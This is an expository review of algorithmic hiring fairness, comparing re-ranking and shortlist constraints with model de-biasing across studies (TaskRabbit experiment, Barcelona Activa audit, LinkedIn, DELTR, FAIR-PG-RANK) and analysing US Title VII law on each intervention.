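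For each job, the participant saw ten candidates, seven men and three women, and picked four in order of preference. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a platform for hiring people for odd jobs. Each showed how many tasks the person had completed, the share of positive reviews and a reliability score. The researchers gave all the candidates common white names so that race wouldn't affect the choices.

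The lists were in TaskRabbit's order, in random order or re-ranked with DetGreedy. The target was 42% women, their share on the platform. In one set of candidates, TaskRabbit had ranked the three women last, and re-ranking to this target moved them to third, fifth and eighth place. The researchers also made versions with the genders swapped, so that women had the men's records and were in the majority.

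Re-ranking generally increased the number of women chosen, but the effect depended on the job and the candidates. It was weaker for jobs where participants persistently preferred one gender, and stronger when the women's profiles resembled the men's. In one set of candidates, by contrast, the two top-ranked men had completed 634 and 395 tasks, while the three women had completed 41, 141 and 7. Moving those women up the list gets them more attention, but participants still see the difference in experience. Re-ranking didn't increase the number of women chosen where participants already chose men and women at equal rates.

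Some participants applied their own ideas of fairness. A few chose from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced people a chance, so moving a woman up could make them less likely to choose her. Others knowingly discriminated against a group in one job and tried to make up for it in another. Sühr and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Peng and co-authors, in which adding candidates from an under-represented group sometimes corrected a skewed outcome, but human bias persisted in certain jobs.

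The participants had no real jobs to fill, and all ten candidates fitted on one screen. Position probably matters more when a recruiter goes through several pages, so the experiment may understate the benefit of moving up a long list. The experiment does show that the same re-ranking rule can work well for one job and poorly for another.

### When the manager agrees with the algorithm

An employer can shortlist more women and end up hiring no more of them, even if the hiring manager has no gender bias. Suppose the manager in the example hires five people from the shortlist of 20. Requiring eight women on the shortlist replaces the three lowest-scoring men with three women who scored lower. If the manager judges applicants exactly as the model does, the five highest scorers get the jobs, and they were on both shortlists, so the constraint doesn't change who is hired. If the manager's judgement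 is unrelated to the model's, everyone on the shortlist has the same chance on average, and the expected number of women hired rises from 1.25 to 2.

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, by Parasurama and Ipeirotis, proves a general version of this result. In its model, men and women are equally able, the manager is unbiased, and fewer women than men apply. To shortlist equal numbers of each, the employer has to set a lower cut-off score for women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average than the shortlisted men. The more closely the manager's judgement matches the score, the more often the manager rejects these women.

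The paper estimates the size of this effect from records of 799,000 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. The average job attracted 233 applicants. About 36 passed the initial screening, seven got past the first interview and two received offers.

The records contain decisions but no scores, so the researchers used résumés and job descriptions to train two language models, one to predict who would pass the screening and the other to predict who would pass the interview. Interview results exist only for people who passed the screening, so when training the second model they gave extra weight to those who had seemed unlikely to pass it. The correlation between the two predicted scores averaged 0.43, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

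They used these correlations to simulate an equal shortlist for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Finalists are the people who get past the first interview.

| Job category | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
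| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Customer service and accounts | 0.44 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

Overall, the equal shortlist raised women's share by 19 percentage points, and about half of that increase remained after the interview. In the simulation without the constraint, women's share was 31% at every stage.

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that the correlation mainly explains the differences between job categories. Finance and legal jobs had the same share of women among applicants, and their shares among finalists were within a point of each other, although their correlations were far apart. Engineering had the lowest share of women among finalists, but also by far the lowest among applicants. A regression across 254 jobs, controlling for the applicants' gender mix, does find an effect of correlation. By its estimates,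 moving from a correlation of 0.35 to 0.49 lowers women's share of finalists by about three points, while a ten-point drop in their share of applicants lowers it by about ten.

These results come from simulations based on real records. None of the companies introduced the equal shortlist as part of the study, and the researchers assumed that managers wouldn't change their behaviour if one did. Managers who knew about a quota might discount the women on the list or read their applications more carefully.

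### Choosing a model that complements the manager

The same theory gives employers a reason to change the model as well as the shortlist. If an employer trains its screening model on managers' past decisions, the model will tend to agree with the managers, which makes an equal shortlist less effective. Training on job performance might make the model's assessments more independent. Independence can also improve the quality of hires, because a model and a manager that are both fairly accurate catch more of each other's mistakes when they use different criteria.

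Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a "complementary" algorithm that uses predictions of what the manager will think:

1. Train one model to give screening scores and another to predict the manager's scores.
2. Shortlist equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores.
3. Among the possible shortlists, prefer one where the men and women have similar predicted scores from the manager.

The method can change the order of candidates within a group, whereas an ordinary quota just takes the highest-scoring women. For example, a woman who ranks tenth on the screening score but whom the manager is likely to rate more highly might take the place of one who ranks eighth.

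In the simulations, this algorithm gave a higher share of women among those hired than five other fairness methods and an unconstrained ranking, with a small loss in quality. But the records didn't include job performance, so the researchers generated artificial quality scores, assuming various correlations with the model's and the manager's judgements. The loss in quality for a real employer is therefore uncertain.

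The method could also reproduce managers' biases. If managers mark down career gaps, the second model will learn to do the same, and the algorithm will favour women without gaps.

### Equal totals in Barcelona

Fair totals can also hide differences between jobs. Suppose ten of the 20 places in the example are for full-time jobs and ten are for part-time ones. A list of 12 men and 8 women meets demographic parity overall, even if all ten people shortlisted for the full-time jobs are men.

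In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) found a milder version of this at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Employers send the agency their vacancies, and an analyst turns each one into a search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst reviews the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

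Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. An audit of these totals alone would have found no problem. The shortlisting rates for different types of job were less equal:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
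| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

For jobs paying less than €15,000, women and men had almost the same chance. Women were also matched to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and a gap remained within 15 of the 20 sectors. Among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

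Some of the disparity arose after the software matched candidates to vacancies. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Re-ranking the software's results might have had little effect if analysts then chose mostly men. A rule on the final shortlist would have covered the analysts' choices too, but only if the agency applied it separately to each type of job.

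The causes of the differences remain unclear. The agency didn't record the analysts' search terms or why they rejected people. TalentClue allowed searches by sex and age, but nobody recorded when analysts used those filters, and the company didn't disclose how its matching worked. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so some of the differences could reflect qualifications. Gender was missing from 24% of the records. The hiring figures are less reliable than the shortlisting figures because the agency didn't systematically collect results from employers.

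The gap between the agency's shortlisting rates for men and women also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favor in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates fell by about half in that period, from roughly 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would have left a gap of about 3.3 points, so the gap narrowed in relative terms as well. The audit found no record of a deliberate intervention that would explain this. An employer that introduced a fairness measure in 2017 and compared the results five years later could easily have credited the measure with a change that would have happened anyway.

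### Which studies compare the two interventions

Most of these studies test output constraints, and two test neither these nor model de-biasing. The de-biasing experiments described earlier mostly measured how a model would treat applications, without tracking whether applicants were hired.

| Study | Model de-biasing | Output constraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geyik and colleagues | Not tested | Tested | Rankings and messages |
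| Sühr and colleagues | Not tested | Tested | Choices by people acting as employers |
| *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* | One training constraint | Tested | Simulated hires |
| Rus and colleagues | Three methods tested | Tested | Top 10 of each ranking |
| Karvonen and Marks | Tested | Not tested | Language models' interview decisions |
| Sariola and colleagues | Tested | Not tested | Models' selections |
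| Behzad and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Rankings |
| Galdón-Clavell | Not tested | Not tested | Matching, shortlisting and hires |

In the most direct comparison, by Rus and colleagues, re-ranking produced better representation in the top 10 than de-biasing did. But no recruiter used the lists, so the study can't show whether the difference would have affected hiring.

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* also compares the equal shortlist with a model trained, using a standard fairness-constraint tool, to equalise error rates for men and women. The training constraint barely changed the share of women hired, while the equal shortlist raised it. This is little evidence about which intervention works better, because the two had different goals. The original model already had similar error rates for men and women, so the training constraint had almost nothing to correct. A fair comparison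 would set the same criterion for both methods.

LinkedIn tried both approaches on People Also Viewed, a feature that recommends profiles to its members. Women with the same score as men were more likely to form connections, so the model's scores for women were too low. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues tested new model inputs and fairness-constrained training, neither of which needed a member's gender when making recommendations, but chose a correction that did use gender. People Also Viewed isn't a hiring tool, however, and a new connection is much easier to measure than a successful hire.

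## Evidence from recommendation and job advertising

A recommender system produces a new ranking of jobs, people or advertisements each time someone opens a page. The employer in the running example makes one shortlist of 20, whereas a job site makes millions of rankings and learns from the clicks on them. The job site also has to be fair both to the people who read its rankings and to those who appear in them.

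### Many rankings and two sides

Repeated searches make it easier to share exposure among candidates, because a site can change who comes first from one search to the next. But they also create a feedback loop. If the same candidate would get half as many clicks in third place as in first, two equally good candidates who spend a month in those places might collect 100 and 200 clicks respectively. A model trained on the raw counts will score the candidate in third place lower, which keeps her there.

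A job seeker receives recommended vacancies and is also ranked when recruiters search for candidates. LinkedIn applies its predictive parity rule only to the people being ranked. For people receiving recommendations, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues instead check that every group gets recommendations above a minimum quality.

According to the survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), most research on fairness to users changes how the model is trained. Methods that adjust the model's results are less common, though they have received more attention than methods that change the data. One method that adjusts results, by Ashokan and Haas, takes the difference between two groups' average ratings in the training data and adds it to one group's predicted ratings. This can bring the averages closer together, but if it adds the same amount to every vacancy a woman sees, the order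 of the vacancies stays the same. A job site would need a different method to change which vacancies she sees first.

### Correcting clicks for position

LinkedIn's recommendations of people to connect with are open to the same feedback loop. Members who rarely use the site get fewer invitations and appear less often in the training data, so the next model may recommend them even less. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, tried to counter this by adjusting the finished scores. Their method for equal opportunity has three steps:

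1. Collect past recommendations that led to an invitation, separately for each group.
2. Correct for position. If a member in third place is half as likely to get an invitation as the same member in first place, count each invitation from third place twice.
3. Replace each new candidate's score with the share of their own group's past successes that scored no higher.

A member who outscores 70% of the successful members in their own group, frequent or infrequent, gets a score of 0.7. Successful members of both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so equal opportunity holds at every cut-off. The order within each group doesn't change. A second version, for equalized odds, moves some scores up or down at random, which can change that order.

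In a live test on LinkedIn, the first version raised invitations to infrequent members by 5.7% and accepted invitations by 4.9%. The second raised them by 2.8% and 2.3%, respectively. Neither version had a statistically significant effect on either measure for frequent members.

In a simulation, the equal-opportunity version also increased clicks, and clicks rose further when Nandy and colleagues applied it more strongly. The simulated scores gave one group an average advantage of 1 to 1.5 points over equally relevant members of the other, while being relevant added only 0.6 to 1.1 points. Clicks increased because removing such a large error improved the ranking as well as its fairness.

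The live test compared active and inactive members, so it doesn't show how the method would work for sex or race. The method also treats an invitation as proof that the person invited is qualified. If members invite fewer women out of prejudice, it will count the women they passed over as unqualified. It also assumes that a lower place in the ranking reduces everyone's chances by the same proportion.

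### DELTR: a penalty on unequal exposure

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, built fairness into the training of the ranker itself. Their method, DELTR, converts each candidate's score $f(x_i)$ into a chance of coming first:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{f(x_i)}}{\sum_k e^{f(x_k)}}.$$

Training then minimises

$$L + \gamma \cdot \max\left(0,\; \bar{P}_{\text{men}} - \bar{P}_{\text{women}}\right)^2,$$

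where $L$ measures the distance from the rankings in the training data, $\bar{P}$ is a group's average chance of coming first, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. (The original formula also includes a constant for the attention that first place receives.) If two men score 1 and two women score 0, each man has a 37% chance and each woman 13%, so the penalty is $0.23^2 = 0.05$ times $\gamma$.

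DELTR's penalty is zero when women have more exposure than men, so it never pushes them further up. Zehlike and colleagues conclude that DELTR can't overcompensate. That is true only if equal exposure is the right goal. The penalty also measures exposure only by the chance of being ranked first, so a ranker could equalise that chance and still give women fewer of the places just below.

Zehlike and colleagues compared DELTR with FA\*IR, which sets a minimum number of protected candidates for every prefix. They applied FA\*IR either to the training data or to the finished ranking. For its target they tried the protected group's share of the data and, where possible, ten points more and ten points less. There were five tasks on three datasets:

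- Ranking experts on 60 topics from the e-mails of 1,092 people. The researchers deliberately biased the training lists by putting male experts above equally expert women.
- Ranking engineering students by predicted first-year grades, with about 675 students in each of five years. They ran this once with women as the protected group and once with students from public schools.
- Ranking law students by predicted first-year grades, using a tenth of a dataset of 21,792. They ran this once for women and once for Black students.

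| Task and protected group | Group's share | DELTR compared with FA\*IR re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, women | 10.5% | DELTR more accurate, FA\*IR closer to equal exposure at its highest target |
| Engineering students, women | 20.2% | Both came close to equal exposure, DELTR lost less accuracy |
| Engineering students, public schools | 34.8% | Same exposure at FA\*IR's highest target, DELTR more accurate |
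| Law students, women | 43.7% | DELTR lost much less accuracy for the same gain in exposure |
| Law students, Black | 6.4% | FA\*IR gave slightly more exposure than DELTR with a small penalty, but was less accurate |

According to the paper's abstract, DELTR did better on both accuracy and exposure in every scenario, but in the first and last rows it did not do better on exposure. Applying FA\*IR to the training data worked worst. Low targets often changed nothing, and high ones could train the ranker to favour people for belonging to the protected group.

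The comparison also put FA\*IR at a disadvantage, because FA\*IR re-ranked the output of a standard ranker that used sex, race or school type as a feature. That ranker had put all the women at the bottom of the expert ranking and all the Black students at the bottom of the law student ranking. A ranker without the protected attribute was more accurate than DELTR on both tasks, and on the expert task it gave men and women almost equal exposure without further correction. Re-ranking the output of this ranker would have been a stronger test of FA\*IR. Cruz and Hardt's rule of choosing the most accurate model first and adjusting it afterwards would also have led to this ranker.

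Leaving out the attribute isn't always best, though. Public-school students got better university grades than private-school students with the same entrance score. A ranker that didn't use school type underrated the public-school students and was among the worst on both accuracy and exposure.

The rankers were linear, so the weight on sex shifted every woman's score by the same amount without changing the order among the women. Adding a constant to the women's scores would have cancelled that shift, but the study didn't try this. FA\*IR's usual test, by contrast, doesn't require any women in the first 20 places when the target is 10.5%.

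### FAIR-PG-RANK: exposure in proportion to merit

DELTR is designed to give groups equal exposure regardless of their merit. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) proposed FAIR-PG-RANK, a ranker that takes merit into account. It learns a stochastic policy, which draws a ranking at random instead of always producing the same one. The policy draws a candidate for first place with probability proportional to $e^{f(x_i)}$, removes that candidate, draws again for second place, and so on.

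Unfairness is the amount by which the group with higher average merit gets more exposure per unit of merit:

$$D = \max\left(0,\; \frac{E_H}{M_H} - \frac{E_L}{M_L}\right),$$

where $E$ is a group's average exposure, $M$ is its average merit, and $H$ and $L$ are the groups with higher and lower merit. Suppose five men each have a 0.89 chance of being relevant and five women 0.88. Sorting by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.59 and the women 0.32, so $D$ is $0.66 - 0.36 = 0.30$. The measure is one-sided because a ranking has to put everyone somewhere. Even a candidate with almost no merit gets some exposure, and strict proportionality would then be impossible.

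Training maximises usefulness minus $\lambda D$. For each search, the algorithm draws a sample of rankings, measures their usefulness and unfairness, and changes the model to make the better ones more likely. This avoids calculating the result for every possible order.

Singh and Joachims say that their method can find biases that re-ranking is "by design, unable to detect". They tested this on simulated searches with ten candidates each, on average eight from a majority and two from a minority. Each candidate had two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with random values between 0 and 3, and a true relevance equal to their sum, capped at 5. For minority candidates, they then replaced $x_2$ with zero without changing the true relevance, as if an employer had lost every woman's result on the second of two tests and recorded it as a zero.

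As $\lambda$ increased, FAIR-PG-RANK gave less weight to $x_2$. For comparison, the researchers estimated relevance with an ordinary regression and re-ranked the candidates under a similar merit-based constraint. Strengthening that constraint made the rankings even less fair. DELTR's penalty had little effect on the unfairness.

### Can re-ranking detect a biased feature?

The re-ranking method failed because it used wrong estimates of merit. If a model just adds the two features, minority candidates score 1.5 on average, although their true average is about 3. If they rank in the last two of the ten places, exposure per unit of true merit is 0.16 for the majority and 0.10 for the minority. Using estimated merit raises the minority's figure to 0.20, so the constraint makes no correction.

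An output constraint that doesn't use estimated merit, such as reserving a fifth of the top places for the minority, would work regardless of what had happened to $x_2$. One can also correct the scores directly. Since $x_2$ averages 1.5, adding 1.5 to every minority candidate's score gives nearly the best estimate available, and it keeps $x_2$ for the majority, for whom it is accurate. FAIR-PG-RANK's model had only one weight for $x_2$, so it couldn't ignore the error without also discarding good information about the majority.

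To find the right correction, one needs the true relevance of some past minority candidates, but FAIR-PG-RANK needs that for its training too. LinkedIn's gender-based correction to People Also Viewed was of this kind. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report how far it and the alternatives reduced the gap in predictive parity:

| Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Many new features, without gender | 13.1% |
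| Selected new features, without gender | 10.7% |
| Gender as a feature | 2.8% |
| Recalibration by gender after training | 0% |

These are offline results, but the correction also narrowed the gap in a live test and raised clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%. Because the correction would show more women's profiles, LinkedIn checked whether it also led to more harassment. The rate at which women accepted connection requests rose by 15%, and they reported slightly fewer requests as unwanted. They replied to messages about 2% less often.

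The table doesn't include FAIR-PG-RANK, so LinkedIn's results don't directly test it. But in a benchmark of almost 400 variations on ten datasets, Hsu and colleagues also found predictive parity hard to achieve without group data. Some of their new methods, which use group data only during training, did help considerably.

The claim about re-ranking therefore holds for methods that accept the model's estimates of merit. Comparing each group's scores with real outcomes can show that a group's scores are too low, but not which feature is responsible. It also can't correct the order within a group. If only half of the minority candidates were missing $x_2$, the developer would have to tell the model which ones.

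Such a correction also requires knowing each candidate's group, which LinkedIn does not know for many members. LinkedIn rejects using deliberately blurred group labels because it would then knowingly give some people the wrong score. FAIR-PG-RANK needs the groups only in training, but it takes merit from the training labels, so labels that understate women's merit would distort its rankings too.

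The accuracy of the underlying ranker matters too. When trained without the fairness term on a standard web-search benchmark, Singh and Joachims' method scored 0.761 for ranking quality with a linear model and 0.771 with a small neural network. An existing ranker built from decision trees scored 0.790. An organisation might do better by re-ranking the output of the more accurate model.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

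DELTR and FAIR-PG-RANK measure exposure over the whole list, including places that people may never look at. KSO-RED, from *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), counts only the first $K$ places. An item is in the top $K$ if it scores higher than the item in place $K+1$. Training adjusts the model in small steps, which is hard to do with a yes-or-no test, so KSO-RED replaces the test with a smooth curve.

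The experiments used film ratings, with films split into groups such as horror and other films. In one set of results for the top 50, KSO-RED cut the difference in exposure from 0.0139 to 0.0095, while ranking quality fell only from 0.577 to 0.572. DELTR reached a difference of 0.0114 with a quality of 0.545. For the top 200, KSO-RED and a version of the new method that considered the whole list both reduced the difference to 0.0012, but the whole-list version had higher quality, at 0.595 compared with 0.590.

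Zhang and colleagues also expect training for fairness to give a better trade-off than re-ranking, but their experiments don't test this because every method they compared acts during training. They prove that their algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the model bring no further improvement, but this doesn't guarantee the best possible trade-off or fair rankings for new users.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* includes a 2026 study by Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner that tests re-ranking on rankings built from pairwise comparisons. They simulated two equally able groups and biased the comparisons against one. In one version, people who already ranked high were more likely to be compared again, creating a feedback loop, and the rankings became less accurate for the disadvantaged group.

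The researchers applied two re-ranking methods to the results. FA\*IR reduced both the difference in exposure and the overall error. Combined with GNNRank, a neural network that turns comparisons into a ranking, it gave the lowest overall error of any method, but the errors still fell more heavily on the disadvantaged group. The other method, EPIRA, equalised exposure without making the ranking more accurate. A third approach, Fairness-Aware PageRank, balances the groups while it builds the ranking and distributed the errors more evenly.

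These results depend partly on how strong the bias is. The researchers also used people's real judgments of who looked older in pairs of photographs, with equal numbers of men and women at each age. The bias against women was weaker than in the simulation. Fairness-Aware PageRank overcorrected for it and was less accurate than methods that ignored gender. EPIRA had little effect, and FA\*IR's software couldn't handle a list of 4,806 photographs. The evidence that FA\*IR improves accuracy therefore comes only from simulations in which the groups were designed to be equally able.

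### Steering a job advertisement

A job advertisement can affect who applies. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements on its platforms. It then built the Variance Reduction System, which it uses for housing, employment and credit advertisements. While a campaign runs, the system compares the people who have seen the advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts further delivery to bring the make-up of the first group closer to that of the second. This is an output constraint whose target distribution is the make-up of the eligible audience. Court oversight under the settlement was due to end in June 2026.

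An advertisement can reach men and women in proportion to their shares of the eligible audience without giving more people a chance to apply. Suppose 60% of the eligible audience are men and 40% are women, and an advertisement has reached 8,000 men and 2,000 women. The platform could match those percentages by reaching another 3,333 women or 5,000 fewer men, but the second change wouldn't help any woman. LinkedIn's fairness policy avoids this by using numbers as well as percentages. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues would count a change from 75 men and 25 women to 75 men and 40 women as a success.

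A platform that reaches more women may reach fewer people overall, because the employer's budget is fixed. Suppose it costs \$1 to reach a man and \$2 to reach a woman, perhaps because other advertisers compete harder for women's attention. The original campaign cost \$12,000. For the same money, a campaign with the right shares of men and women reaches about 5,140 men and 3,430 women, which is 1,430 more women but 14% fewer people in total.

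The result also depends on whether the platform counts people or viewings. If it showed the advertisement a second time to the same 2,000 women, their viewings would double, but no additional women would learn about the job. An evaluation of such a system should therefore report how many different people in each group saw the advertisement and what it cost to reach them.

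## What discrimination law allows

A rejected woman may sue if the employer keeps its shortlist of 15 men and 5 women, and a man who loses his place may sue if the employer moves three places from men to women. Both could have a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on job discrimination, but they would have to prove different things.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

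Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, even with a good motive. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately screens out one group and that the employer can't justify, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into the statute (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026).

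Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe three stages in a disparate impact case:

1. The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would have met the employer's needs.

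An output constraint lowers the risk of a disparate impact claim, but it uses each applicant's sex during selection, which raises the risk of a disparate treatment claim. De-biasing the model can often limit that use to training. Raghavan and Kim report that developers of hiring tools have largely avoided methods that take an applicant's group as an input, for fear that a court would call this discrimination.

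### Section 703(l): no separate cut-offs on tests

Section 703(l) of Title VII, added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cut-offs for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) traces the ban to a dispute over the General Aptitude Test Battery, which state employment services used when referring people to employers. The services converted raw scores into percentiles within each racial group, so a raw score of 300 might put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd. Selecting the top 10% of men and the top 10% of women also ranks applicants only against their own group.

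Courts have applied the section strictly. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the city of Shreveport had used different cut-offs when it separated civil service exam scores by race and sex, and that even a valid affirmative action plan couldn't justify this. Another said in 2001 that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would also break the rule. So the employer in the example can't avoid the rule by adding six points to the women's scores instead of lowering their cut-off from 74 to 68. Courts have accepted separate standards for men and women on physical tests, such as 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, but because of physiological differences that have no parallel in a résumé score.

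It is less clear whether a screening model is an "employment related test". Bent argues that it isn't, because Congress used the broader phrase "employment practice" elsewhere in Title VII and the 1991 debates were about ability tests. On this reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could require a school grade average of 3.0 from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants, because a grade average isn't the employer's test. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, more cautiously suggests that a model that relies on historical data, such as the contents of a résumé, might fall outside the section, while one that measures responses to assigned tasks would be closer to a test. A vendor's game or scored video interview would then be riskier to adjust than a résumé ranking.

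Section 703(l) doesn't mention age or disability. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination statute, which protects workers aged 40 and over, doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. An output constraint that reserves places for older applicants therefore carries much less legal risk under federal law than one that reserves places for women.

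### Ricci v. DeStefano: changing the results afterwards

New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. The results made ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant, all of them white, and nine eligible for promotion to captain, of whom seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city refused to certify the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that this refusal was disparate treatment. The city could have justified it only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

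A low selection ratio doesn't meet that standard, because the employer also has to consider its own defences. Bent points out that a model built to predict job performance may well count as job-related. The employer would then probably win a disparate impact case, so it couldn't use the fear of losing one to justify a constraint. Evidence that the records understate women's qualifications would help the employer justify the constraint, because it would weaken the claim that the model measures who can do the job.

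Timing also matters, because the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that runs its model, sees 15 men and 5 women, and then rearranges the list is closer to New Haven's position than one that changes the model before the vacancy opens. Kim reads the decision narrowly, as protecting people who had relied on an announced exam. Few applicants prepare for a résumé-screening model in that way, so on this reading Ricci rarely prevents an employer from changing or abandoning one.

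### Bent and Kim on race-aware design

Bent and Kim both want to leave employers room to correct biased models, but they disagree about where the legal analysis starts. Bent assumes that a court would treat any race-aware fairness constraint as disparate treatment unless the employer could justify it. A rejected applicant could show causation by running the system with and without the constraint. In the example this is easy, since the men ranked 13th to 15th among male applicants were on the old list but aren't on the new one.

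The most promising defence, in Bent's view, is voluntary affirmative action, which the Supreme Court accepted in United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979) and Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987). A valid plan has to meet three conditions:

- It responds to a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job category.
- It doesn't unnecessarily restrict other people's rights or completely bar their advancement.
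- It is temporary, if it sets aside a specific number of positions.

An engineering company that employs few women could probably meet the first condition, but one with a balanced workforce couldn't, however skewed its new model was. Bent would therefore relax the condition so that a likely disparity in the model's results would be enough to meet it. Reserving eight of 20 places could also conflict with the third condition, because a company that built this rule permanently into its software would have trouble calling it temporary.

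Kim objects that this concedes too much. An employer should need the affirmative action defence only if it has discriminated, and much de-biasing isn't discrimination. Suppose supervisors rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. Removing those ratings from the training data takes race into account, but white applicants have no right to a model that gives them an unfair advantage. Kim says that collecting more data on an under-represented group isn't discrimination either, nor is choosing a better outcome to predict. For example, a health-care algorithm had used past spending to estimate medical need, which understated the needs of Black patients because they received less care. Predicting chronic illness instead greatly reduced the disparity.

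Kim also questions whether a rejected applicant could prove causation. A developer who ignored race would still have had to choose among many datasets, features and training methods, and researchers have found that removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else, so no single "correct" model shows who would otherwise have been selected. This argument is strong for a model rebuilt on new data with a new target, but weaker for a fairness penalty added to an otherwise finished design, because the developer can set the penalty to zero, retrain with everything else fixed and compare the two lists.

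However, Kim doesn't defend proportional targets. Selecting a fixed percentage of each racial group, or adjusting scores to produce that result, would probably violate the law even if section 703(l) didn't apply, because courts are particularly suspicious of quotas. The two scholars therefore disagree much more about de-biasing than about a rule requiring demographic parity, which both consider open to legal challenge.

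Later Supreme Court decisions have made Bent's defence harder to rely on. In 2023 the Court rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case didn't concern Title VII, but the Court showed little sympathy for the reasoning behind earlier affirmative action decisions. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Court held that members of majority groups don't face a higher burden of proof in Title VII cases. These decisions affect Kim's argument less because it depends less on affirmative action.

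### Applying the rules to each intervention

Kim wrote in 2022 that no court had decided how these rules apply to race-aware algorithms. The table therefore gives only likely positions under Title VII.

| Intervention | Uses a new applicant's group | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Different cut-offs or added points | Yes | Unlawful for an employment test, otherwise disparate treatment without a valid affirmative action plan |
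| Re-ranking to a target share | Yes | Much the same, with added suspicion of quotas |
| Better data, corrected labels or a better target | No | Lawful on Kim's analysis, contestable on Bent's if the method builds in a racial constraint |
| Dropping a proxy that has no good justification | No | Probably lawful |
| Automated training towards equal selection rates | Usually not | Uncertain |
| Editing a language model's activations | No | Probably defensible, but untested |

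Re-ranking doesn't change anyone's score, but it may still "alter the results" of a test under Section 703(l), and it places some applicants lower because of their group. LinkedIn's use of DetGreedy was easier to defend than the same rule would be on an employer's shortlist, because LinkedIn was ordering search results and recruiters could still contact anyone they found. But Section 703(l) covers the "referral" of candidates as well as their selection, so a service that sends employers a fixed list would be at greater legal risk.

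Automated retraining is hard to classify. Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine in which a vendor tests a model for unequal selection rates, removes the features that contribute most, rebuilds the model and repeats the process until it passes. An employer could argue that it was only looking for a fair, neutral method. Bent accepts that a similar argument is available for group constraints but warns that it invites comparison with a quota. Kim would ask why the vendor removed each feature. For example, the fact that career gaps don't predict performance in the job is a much better reason to remove them than the fact that doing so raised the ratio of selection rates to 0.8.

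Activation editing applies the same operation to every résumé and doesn't target any proportion of Black or female candidates, so it is similar to hiding names from a recruiter. The main legal risk may be that it fails to remove the bias. If the edited model still rejects most people with career gaps, women could bring a disparate impact claim.

An employer can also lengthen the shortlist for everyone, for example to 30 places, without considering anyone's sex. Kim cites the Duffy case, in which an employer had widened its search to attract a more diverse pool and the court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people isn't a legal harm. But if the employer reserved the ten extra places for women, men with higher scores could say it had passed them over.

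### The four-fifths rule in court

The four-fifths ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978 to decide which employers to investigate. The agencies called it a rule of thumb. Raghavan and Kim show that courts have generally declined to treat it as the test for disparate impact, so whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer is liable.

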